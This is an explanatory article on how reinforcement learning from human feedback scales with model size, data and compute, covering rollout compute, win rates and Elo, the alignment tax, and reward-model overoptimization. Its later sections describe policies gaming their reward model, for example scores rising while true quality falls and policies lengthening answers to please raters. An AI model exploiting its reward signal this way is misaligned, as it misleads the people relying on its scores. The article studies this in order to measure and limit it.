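# How RLHF with policy gradients scales with model size, data and compute

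## What is being scaled, and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its own answers. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. During RLHF, the model answers prompts, a second system scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. RLHF helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers now use much the same methods to train models that reason through mathematics and code.

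RLHF with policy gradients can be scaled by increasing the size of the policy or reward model, the number of prompts, the number of responses sampled per prompt, the number of gradient updates, or total compute. Measuring the effect requires a unit for the input and a metric for the result. Researchers have not agreed on either, and changing the unit can change which of two methods appears more efficient.

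### One cycle of training

The policy is the language model being trained. Each cycle starts with a batch of prompts from the training set. For each prompt, the policy writes one or more complete answers, or rollouts, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities, so two rollouts for the same prompt usually differ. A scorer gives each rollout a numerical reward. The algorithm turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than some expected level. It then changes the policy's weights to make the tokens of better-than-expected rollouts more likely and those of worse-than-expected rollouts less likely. The term "policy gradient" refers to this step. The updated policy answers the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of updates.

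In classic RLHF the scorer is a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. In the usual training method, described by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) in *Does RLHF Scale?*, people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between the two scores predicts which one people prefer. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means about an 88 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

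The policy does not maximize this reward alone. Its objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, r the reward, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each answer and the starting model's, and averages. The coefficient β sets an exchange rate: at β = 0.04, an extra unit of divergence pays only if it brings more than 0.04 of extra reward. The penalty is there because a reward model only stands in for people, and a policy that drifts far enough can collect high scores for answers that people dislike.

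Most of the scaling literature uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward used to compute the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. If the critic predicts 0.6 and the answer earns 0.9, the advantage is roughly 0.3. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid needing one. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage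 is zero and the prompt gives no learning signal. Both algorithms clip the update, which limits how far one step can push a token's probability.

GRPO computes an answer's advantage only by comparing it with the other answers in its group. Practitioners therefore often draw far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt with GRPO, while Hou and colleagues treat a single answer per prompt as their PPO baseline.

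### Two kinds of reward

Preference RLHF takes its reward from a reward model trained on human preferences. Verifiable-reward RL takes it from a program that compares the final answer with a known result or runs tests on the code, and usually gives a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The rest of the training cycle is the same, so findings about the training system, such as how much compute a rollout takes, apply to both, but findings about how much performance improves with more training carry over only partly.

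The main reason is that the meaning of a rising reward depends on how answers are scored. When a program checks the answers, a higher reward on fresh prompts means a higher rate of correct answers, provided the checker is sound. When a reward model scores them, the rise may reflect better answers or the reward model's mistakes. The objectives often differ too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained mainly on checkable math problems and used no KL penalty. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, kept the penalty on easy math problems and dropped it on hard ones, where training was more stable without it.

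The two kinds of reward also differ in how often scores tie. Scores of 0 and 1 often tie, which leaves many prompts without a signal. Reward-model scores hardly ever tie, but GRPO magnifies trivial gaps between them. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 receive advantages of −1 and +1, just as a wrong and a right answer would. A rule for choosing the number of samples per prompt might therefore work for only one kind of reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of models that learn to solve chess puzzles, lists its exact right-or-wrong reward as a limitation, since language tasks often involve partial credit or open-ended judgment.

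Several studies fall between the two kinds. Hou and colleagues trained one reward model on both preference pairs and correctness labels, and emphasized reasoning tasks. *DeepSeekMath* also used a learned reward model, but trained it on labels from a correctness rule. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, had another language model grade each answer against a written rubric instead of using human comparisons or a checking program.

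### Counting compute

The simplest unit of RL compute is the rollout. Cheng and colleagues split the total number of rollouts, C, into three factors:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of different prompts in one update, n the number of samples per prompt, and M the number of updates. The split among them affects training time as well as compute, because more GPUs can generate the samples for a larger B_p or n in parallel, whereas the M updates have to happen one after another.

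In a small GRPO run, Latif and colleagues trained a 3.09-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests and still help with harmless ones. Each of the 300 updates used 8 prompts with 8 samples per prompt, so C = 8 × 8 × 300 = 19,200 rollouts. The training set held 1,000 prompts, so each prompt came up 2.4 times on average. C would be the same with 32 prompts per update, 2 samples per prompt and 300 updates, or with 8 prompts per update, 32 samples per prompt and 75 updates, but the three runs might not produce equally good models.

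The rollouts contained 14.3 million generated tokens, about 745 per rollout. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass, which computes the model's output, takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per token for a model with N parameters. A training step, which adds a backward pass to compute how to change each weight, takes about 6N. GRPO with a KL penalty uses 2N to generate each token, 2N to run the frozen reference model over it and 6N to update the model, or 10N in total. The run therefore used 10 × 3.09 billion × 14.3 million ≈ 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP. This figure leaves out reading the prompts, the judge's grading and the validation tests. It also assumes that the trainer does not run the old policy over the answers a second time. If it does, the run used 12N per token, or 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP in total.

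Latif and colleagues compared this run with evolution strategies. In each round, this method scores 30 copies of the model, each with random noise added to its weights, and moves the model's weights toward the copies that scored well. It needs no backward pass, so it uses only 2N FLOPs per token.

| Method | Rollouts | Generated tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19,200 | 14.3 million | 10N | 4.4 × 10^17 |
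| Evolution strategies, with a pull toward the starting weights | 90,000 | 59.8 million | 2N | 3.7 × 10^17 |

Evolution strategies used 4.7 times as many rollouts as GRPO and about 4.2 times as many tokens, but fewer FLOPs.

The multiplier on N also depends on the recipe. Without a reference model it falls to 8N, the figure that *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses for a recipe called LUFFY. That recipe runs for 500 updates on 128 prompts with 7 samples each, which makes 448,000 rollouts averaging 2,200 tokens. For a policy of about 7 billion parameters, this takes about 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP, more than a hundred times the small run above. Preference RLHF also needs compute for the reward model, which a checking program avoids. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) accounts for this by adding the reward model's parameters to the policy's when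 it calculates the compute per rollout token. By the same arithmetic, PPO with a reward model and a critic that both match the policy in size takes 18N to 20N per token, about double the GRPO figure, compared with 6N for pretraining.

These rules assume that the update uses every token the policy generates. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) avoids this assumption by counting sampling tokens and update tokens separately. The two counts can differ widely. In the agent-training runs of *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation took 89 percent of the FLOP and updating took 11 percent, whereas the 8N rule would give 25 and 75 percent. One cause is that the trainer discards any group whose rollouts all received the same reward, so those rollouts add to generation compute but not to update compute.

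GPU-hours include time that a FLOP count misses. The small GRPO run took 5.71 hours on eight A100 chips, or 45.7 GPU-hours, and averaged less than 1 percent of the chips' rated peak speed. Generating text token by token, waiting for a judge and copying weights between chips all take time but few FLOP. Khatri and colleagues report their results in GPU-hours, and one of their larger efficiency gains came from a scheduling method that cut idle time, which a count of rollouts would not show. However, GPU-hours on different generations of chips are not directly comparable.

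A conclusion can still hold when the unit of measurement changes. Cheng and colleagues budget compute in rollouts because nobody knows in advance how long a policy's answers will become. When they refitted their results in tokens, the best number of samples per prompt still rose with compute and then leveled off, though it rose more slowly because the policies at the high-compute end wrote longer answers.

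### Measuring the result

The basic measure in verifiable-reward RL is the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct. Khatri and colleagues compute it from 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, once every 100 updates. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k tries, and policies with the same pass rate can differ on it. For example, a policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass rate of 50 percent, and so does a policy that solves every problem half of the time. On pass@4, the first policy still scores 50 percent, but the second scores 94 percent. Cheng and colleagues also report worst@k, the share of problems solved on all k tries. On worst@4, the first policy scores 50 percent and the second scores 6 percent.

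The choice of metric matters because RL may make a model's answers more consistent. *DeepSeekMath* reports that RL raised the accuracy of a majority vote among K answers but did not raise pass@K. It attributes this to training making correct answers more frequent without adding much fundamental ability. Testing this at large K takes many samples, and *Reuse your FLOPs* draws 256 per problem.

Best-of-n sounds like pass@k but includes a choice. The model writes n answers, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and only that answer counts. Best-of-n accuracy can never exceed pass@n on the same samples, since the reward model can pick a correct answer only where one exists. Hou and colleagues use it to test reward models without training a policy at all. (The "best@k" of Cheng and colleagues is pass@k under another name.)

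Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so researchers often use the human win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model's answer to a baseline model's. At 50 percent, people prefer the two models equally often. The win rate depends on the baseline, the prompts and the raters, so a model that scores 70 percent in one study isn't necessarily better than one that scores 60 percent in another. It also can't exceed 100 percent, so it rises more slowly once a model is far better than the baseline, even if the model could still improve a lot.

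The choice of test prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 test prompts at random from the collection that supplied the training prompts. These held-out prompts give smooth curves that suit forecasting, but they test only the kind of problem the policy has trained on. Outside benchmarks, such as the 2024 problems of the AIME mathematics competition, test whether the gain carries over to other problems. In their experiments, the held-out pass rate and the benchmark scores usually rose together, but in runs with small batches the pass rate kept climbing after the benchmark scores had stalled. Training reward is an even weaker guide than the held-out pass rate. Latif and colleagues compared three methods and found that GRPO had the highest average training reward but the smallest improvement on the final test, which removed a safety instruction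 present during training.

### The standard that pretraining sets

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes the two best-known results, both of which concern pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. A power law in compute has the form L = L_∞ + a · C^(−b), where L_∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. With b = 0.05, say, every tenfold increase in compute closes about 11 percent of the remaining distance to the floor. Developers can therefore fit the formula to small runs and forecast the result of a large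 one before starting it. Cheng and colleagues apply the same test to RL, calling a scaling law predictable only if a trend measured at small budgets extends to larger ones. The power law is harder to apply to RL pass rates, which cannot exceed 100 percent, so Khatri and colleagues fit a curve that levels off instead.

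## Human preference gains at different policy sizes

Researchers can easily measure pretraining loss at many model sizes. Preference RLHF aims to produce answers that people prefer, so measuring its gains at several sizes means paying people to compare answers. Three teams did this and published their results between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. All three trained policies with PPO against reward models fitted to human comparisons. Those policies are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

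A large policy may end up better than a small one after RLHF simply because it started out better. RLHF may also improve the large policy more, but checking this requires measuring each policy before and after training.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The baseline was each post author's own summary. Labelers agreed with the researchers about which summary was better 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

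Labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written ones in 61 percent of comparisons. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43 percent. The 6.7B policy won about 65 percent after a correction for length, which lowered its figure by about 5 points from near 70. The same correction would lower the 1.3B policy's figure to about 56 percent.

Correcting for length matters because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write up to the length limit, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. At 6.7B, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the RLHF policy and the supervised one.

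The larger setup produced better summaries, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of policy size. The reward model and critic were always the same size as the policy, so the 6.7B policy also trained with a better reward model. A forum commentary, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, objected that the labelers who judged the final summaries were apparently the people whose preferences had trained the reward model, which would favor any policy tuned to their taste. That objection mostly affects the comparison between RLHF and supervised training, since both RLHF policies would have had the same advantage.

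### From win rates to Elo scores

Win rates are awkward to subtract, so researchers often convert them to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the standard formula. If a model's Elo score is Δ points above its opponent's, its expected win rate p is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

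and solving for Δ gives

Δ = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The 1.3B RLHF policy won 61 percent of comparisons against the human-written summaries. Its odds of winning were 0.61/0.39, or 1.56, and multiplying the base-10 logarithm of those odds (0.194) by 400 puts it 78 points above the human baseline. The larger supervised model won 43 percent, which puts it 49 points below the baseline. Given this 127-point gap, the formula predicts that the 1.3B RLHF policy would win about 67 percent of direct comparisons with the larger supervised model. On the same scale, moving from the 1.3B to the 6.7B setup added about 70 points before the length correction.

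Converting win rates to Elo also corrects for their bunching up near 100 percent. An increase from 50 to 60 percent equals 70 Elo points, while an increase from 85 to 95 percent equals 210.

Differences in reward also convert to Elo, at about 174 points per unit of reward, but the result is only the reward model's prediction. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers rate a policy at several points during training, the policy improved, but its Elo scores did not match the reward model's predictions.

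Comparing gains across sizes also requires a common baseline. Suppose that, after RLHF, a 1B policy beats its own starting model 75 percent of the time and a 50B policy beats its own starting model 65 percent of the time. The small policy might still lose nearly every comparison with the large one, because each win rate is measured against a different starting model. The figures also don't prove that RLHF helped the small policy more, since a rater may easily tell a bad answer from a passable one but struggle to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Similarly, the reward model of Bai and colleagues picked the preferred answer in 74 percent of pairs from their earliest models but only 67 percent of pairs from their RLHF models.

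The remedy is to test all four models against one opponent, with the same raters and prompts. This puts the models on a single Elo scale, where the gain at each size is the difference between two scores. The opponent should be of middling quality, because if it nearly always loses, the results can't distinguish between the models that beat it.

Even a common scale is reliable only if models rank in the same order on different prompts. When Bai and colleagues compared two of their assistants with professional writers, crowdworkers chose the assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers 56 percent of the time, but the one trained only for helpfulness just 51 percent of the time. This was inconsistent with the team's other rankings, probably because the writers' prompts differed from those crowdworkers usually wrote.

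### Why a 1.3B model beat GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to general requests rather than summaries. They took versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned each on answers written by labelers, and then trained it with PPO. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were also trained on some ordinary pretraining text during RL.

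About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test judged answers to prompts from OpenAI customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They compared every model with the same baseline, the 175B model after supervised fine-tuning alone, which the team chose because its quality was near the middle of the range. The team trained the policies of all three sizes with the same 6B reward model, so this design isolates policy size better than the summarization study did.

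In the best-known result, raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. They also preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt. These win rates convert to leads of 301 and 156 Elo points, so the prompt closed about half the gap without any training.

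The effect of the prompt suggests that GPT-3 did not reliably treat an instruction as a task to carry out. Pretraining had taught it to continue text, and the text that follows an instruction is not always an answer. In one example, which the researchers picked to illustrate the problem, someone asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, while the 175B InstructGPT wrote the story. People will often prefer a small model's attempt at a task to a large model's response that doesn't attempt it, even if the large model could write the better story.

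RL accounts for only part of InstructGPT's 301-point Elo lead over GPT-3. In a separate test among 175B models, InstructGPT won 73.4 percent of comparisons with the supervised baseline, a lead of 176 points. If Elo points are comparable across these tests, RL contributed roughly 176 of the 301 points, and the labelers' demonstrations contributed most of the rest.

For these prompts and raters, training on human feedback therefore increased human preference more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. RL on the 175B model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. But the larger model in the comparison had not been trained on human feedback, so the result is not evidence that a 1.3B policy would match a 175B policy if both had received RLHF.

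The 1.3B InstructGPT still trailed the 175B GPT-3 in knowledge and skill. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, InstructGPT scored 55 percent and GPT-3 scored 78 percent. In French-to-English translation, InstructGPT scored 25.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and GPT-3 scored 38.9. The customers' prompts did not test these abilities much. About 57 percent were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent were for classification or answers to questions.

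Ouyang and colleagues tested two other explanations for the preference for InstructGPT. Prompts written for instruction-following models could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The policies could also have merely learned the tastes of the labelers who supplied the training data, so the team hired another group who had supplied none. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which answers the objection raised against the summarization work, at least for this study.

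### Seven sizes of assistant

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic covered the widest range of sizes, with seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork each chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time, well below the rate in the summarization study, so individual votes were noisier.

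The baseline was a 52B "context-distilled" model with no RL training. To make it, the team placed sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in front of the text, recorded the model's predictions, and trained the model to make the same predictions without the samples. The team also rated smaller context-distilled models, which were the starting points for RLHF. This let the study compare policies of different sizes on one scale before and after RLHF.

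Elo rose with size for both groups, and the two lines on the plot were roughly parallel. RLHF added a similar number of Elo points across the range, and the larger policies kept their head start. Even policies more than fifty times smaller than the largest one improved. (Benchmarks can give a different picture: Hou and colleagues later found smaller gains for larger policies.)

The parallel lines fit a pattern that Bai and colleagues saw during training. When one reward model scored policies of every size, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and the slopes were similar across sizes. If the slopes are equal, a developer could run RL on a small policy, measure a large model's score before training, and estimate the large policy's score after training. Bai and colleagues offered this as a conjecture, and the estimate would be of reward, which can diverge from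 human preference.

Two features of the experiment make the equal gains less certain. Nearly all the human comparisons involved answers from 52B models, so reward models scored small policies on text unlike their training data. Small policies were also harder to keep stable, and the team stopped some runs early. Without these problems, RLHF might have improved small policies more.

The slope of Elo against model size also depends on how the models sample text. The context-distilled models' Elo scores were closer together than those of comparable models in an earlier Anthropic study. The team attributed this mainly to no longer using top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, though the raters and their expectations may also have changed.

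### The cost on other benchmarks

RLHF can make a model more pleasant to use but worse at something else, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues measured average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion, and found this loss only in models smaller than about 10 billion parameters. After RLHF, their 13B and 52B models scored higher without worked examples in the prompt and about the same with them.

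Programming followed the same pattern. Models already fine-tuned on Python code were given RLHF on ordinary conversation, which contained almost no code. On HumanEval, where a model writes short functions and a program tests them, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. The gain was modest, and giving the large model a suitable prompt instead of RLHF improved its score slightly more. RLHF also improved scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and larger models improved more.

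Size may not be the only cause of the small models' losses. The human feedback data came from the 52B models, so the reward model was best fitted to their style, and the researchers named this as a possible reason. They also warned that their multiple-choice format helped large models and hurt small ones, which can make progress look more sudden than it is.

The InstructGPT results don't show the alignment tax disappearing as models get larger. The table gives the change in each score between GPT-3 and a policy of the same size after supervised fine-tuning and PPO, both tested without worked examples. In the last three columns, the policy also trained on pretraining text during RL.

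| Test | PPO, 1.3B | PPO, 6B | PPO, 175B | With pretraining text, 1.3B | With pretraining text, 6B | With pretraining text, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
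| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |

With PPO alone, scores fell the most for the largest policy on three of the four tests. On the two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2, the decline grew with each increase in model size, partly because the larger GPT-3 models started with higher scores. Adding pretraining text to PPO training turned the HellaSwag declines into gains and removed most of the 175B policy's decline on SQuADv2, but DROP scores barely recovered.

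Bai and colleagues relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, while the other study used SQuADv2, DROP and translation, which require the model to write an answer that matches a reference. They also skipped the stage, included in the other study, in which a model imitates labelers' demonstrations. A threshold of 10 billion parameters therefore describes Bai and colleagues' experiment but is a poor rule for RLHF in general.

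### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. They used online direct preference optimization (online DPO) instead of policy gradients. This method samples two stories from the current policy, uses a judge model of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better one, and updates the policy directly on that choice. The Elo scores came from a fixed 32B judge trained on Reddit votes, not from human raters. That judge agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't show how well it rates stories written by a heavily trained policy.

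Their main findings concern the judge that supplies the reward, but one result also matters for comparing policy sizes. A 4B policy trained with one judge peaked at 803 Elo and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Another 4B policy, trained with an off-the-shelf judge, never scored as high but was at 542 at that step. Which policy looks better depends on whether one compares peaks or final scores. Policies of different sizes may also peak at different times, so comparing them at a single step could rank them wrongly.

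Two other recent papers varied the size of the reward or preference model instead of the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested reward models from 7B to 72B on a single 7B policy, and *WorldPM* (2025) studied preference models from 1.5B to 72B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained two policies, but they were close in size (7B and 8B) and came from different model families. It scored them on ArenaHard, MT-Bench and WildBench, where a language model grades the answers, and used human judgments only to check the reward model.

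AI judges are faster and cheaper than human raters, which weakens the case for paying people to compare a series of policies. But they can make the same errors as the reward model, in which case a policy that exploits those errors would score well with both. Human comparisons of released models don't isolate the effect of policy size. If a developer releases only one size, outsiders have no smaller version to compare it with, and if it releases several, they may differ in more than parameter count. Training now often combines demonstrations, preference RLHF and verifiable-reward RL, so a difference in win rate between two released models reflects all of these stages.

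## Reward model size and overoptimization

In preference RLHF, a rising reward-model score mostly reflects better answers at first. After enough updates, the policy learns to produce answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model, and quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it limits how much training is worth doing against any one reward model. It resembles overfitting, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes overfitting to training data that are too narrow and overoptimization to relying too heavily on an outside signal.

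Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute most overoptimization to noise in the reward model's scores and to answers unlike its training data. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then selects for errors that raise the score as well as for good answers. If quality and error have equal variance, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Such noise slows improvement but can't make quality fall. That happens when the policy produces kinds of answers the reward model didn't learn from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and RL will then lengthen answers past the point where length helps.

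*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives a limit on the resulting error. For rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward differ by at most C × E. E is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the kind of data it trained on. C measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those data, and equals 1 if they haven't moved. If E = 0.1 and C = 3, a policy with an average learned reward of 0.9 could have an average true reward of 0.6. This is a worst case, and nobody can measure E without knowing the true reward. But a better reward model lowers E, while training the policy further tends to raise C.

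### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the decline with human raters would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard of quality instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. On the gold scale, 0 is the starting policy's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

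On one riddle from the best-of-n runs, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", selecting for a higher proxy score sometimes lowered the gold score. From 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic in this way, but averages over many questions formed smooth curves.

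### Two curves and their peaks

The fitted laws use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for RL it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how soon the improvement runs out. The team chose these forms because they fitted the data well, not because a theory required them. The RL form can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

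The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.) For RL, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β · e^(α/β − 1). Past the peak, the gold score falls back to its starting level at 2 times the peak's d for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for RL.

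The paper shows its coefficients only in charts, so the numbers in these examples are illustrative. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, best-of-n reaches its peak gold score of 0.6 at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching this peak takes about 147 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples.

For RL, take α = 0.3 and β = 0.10, and suppose that a larger reward model would lower β to 0.09.

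| KL divergence | d | Gold score, β = 0.10 | Gold score, β = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.7 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 (peak) | 0.89 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.93 (peak) |
| 218 | 14.8 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Cutting β by 10 percent nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak score by about a quarter. In this example, stopping too early also lowers the score less than stopping too late. With β = 0.10, stopping at half the peak's d loses 15 percent of the best score, while going to twice the peak's d loses 39 percent.

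The team chose the formula for the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples. The RL law also extrapolated from low to higher KL divergences, but this was a weaker test because the team had already seen the later data when they chose its form.

KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing PPO with best-of-n, because PPO moves much farther from the starting policy for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

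### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results throughout the range. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with reward model size. For RL, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β changed, falling as the reward model grew. Under the RL law, a larger reward model therefore makes little difference at the start of training but matters more as training continues.

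More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over them gave 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

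Policy size seemed to have little effect on overoptimization. A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. The results were similar with a 12-million-parameter and a 3B reward model. But two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

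### What this implies for a training budget

Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If the gold score peaks at update 1,000, the RL law implies that the whole gain disappears by about update 2,700. Compute used for updates beyond the peak therefore makes the policy worse. The same resources could go toward more comparisons or a larger reward model, which would need more compute to score every rollout. Either would postpone the peak.

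In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping and was no substitute for a better reward model. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

How far more comparisons can postpone the peak is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

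√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of many such draws beats the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, and M comparisons can rank only a limited number of answers. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

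To test this, they trained proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70B gold model. For the 0.6B proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for log M and 57.1 percent for M. Returns to more data therefore diminish fast, but the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well. Statistical tests with the larger proxies favored the square root. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples, not trained policies. PPO uses up KL divergence faster, so the figure of 2.3 units is not a suitable setting for PPO.

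Another option is to stop before the peak, collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k such rounds would add β · d · log k to the gold score, if α and β stayed constant and distances added up across rounds. In the illustrative RL example, going from one round to two at d = 7.4 would add 0.51, and going from two to four would add another 0.51. They expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

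Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, using preferences from a 7B gold model. After one round, the gold score turned negative once KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive. Most methods improved little after the third round, however, and some overoptimization remained. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest, which fits the finding that more data helps.

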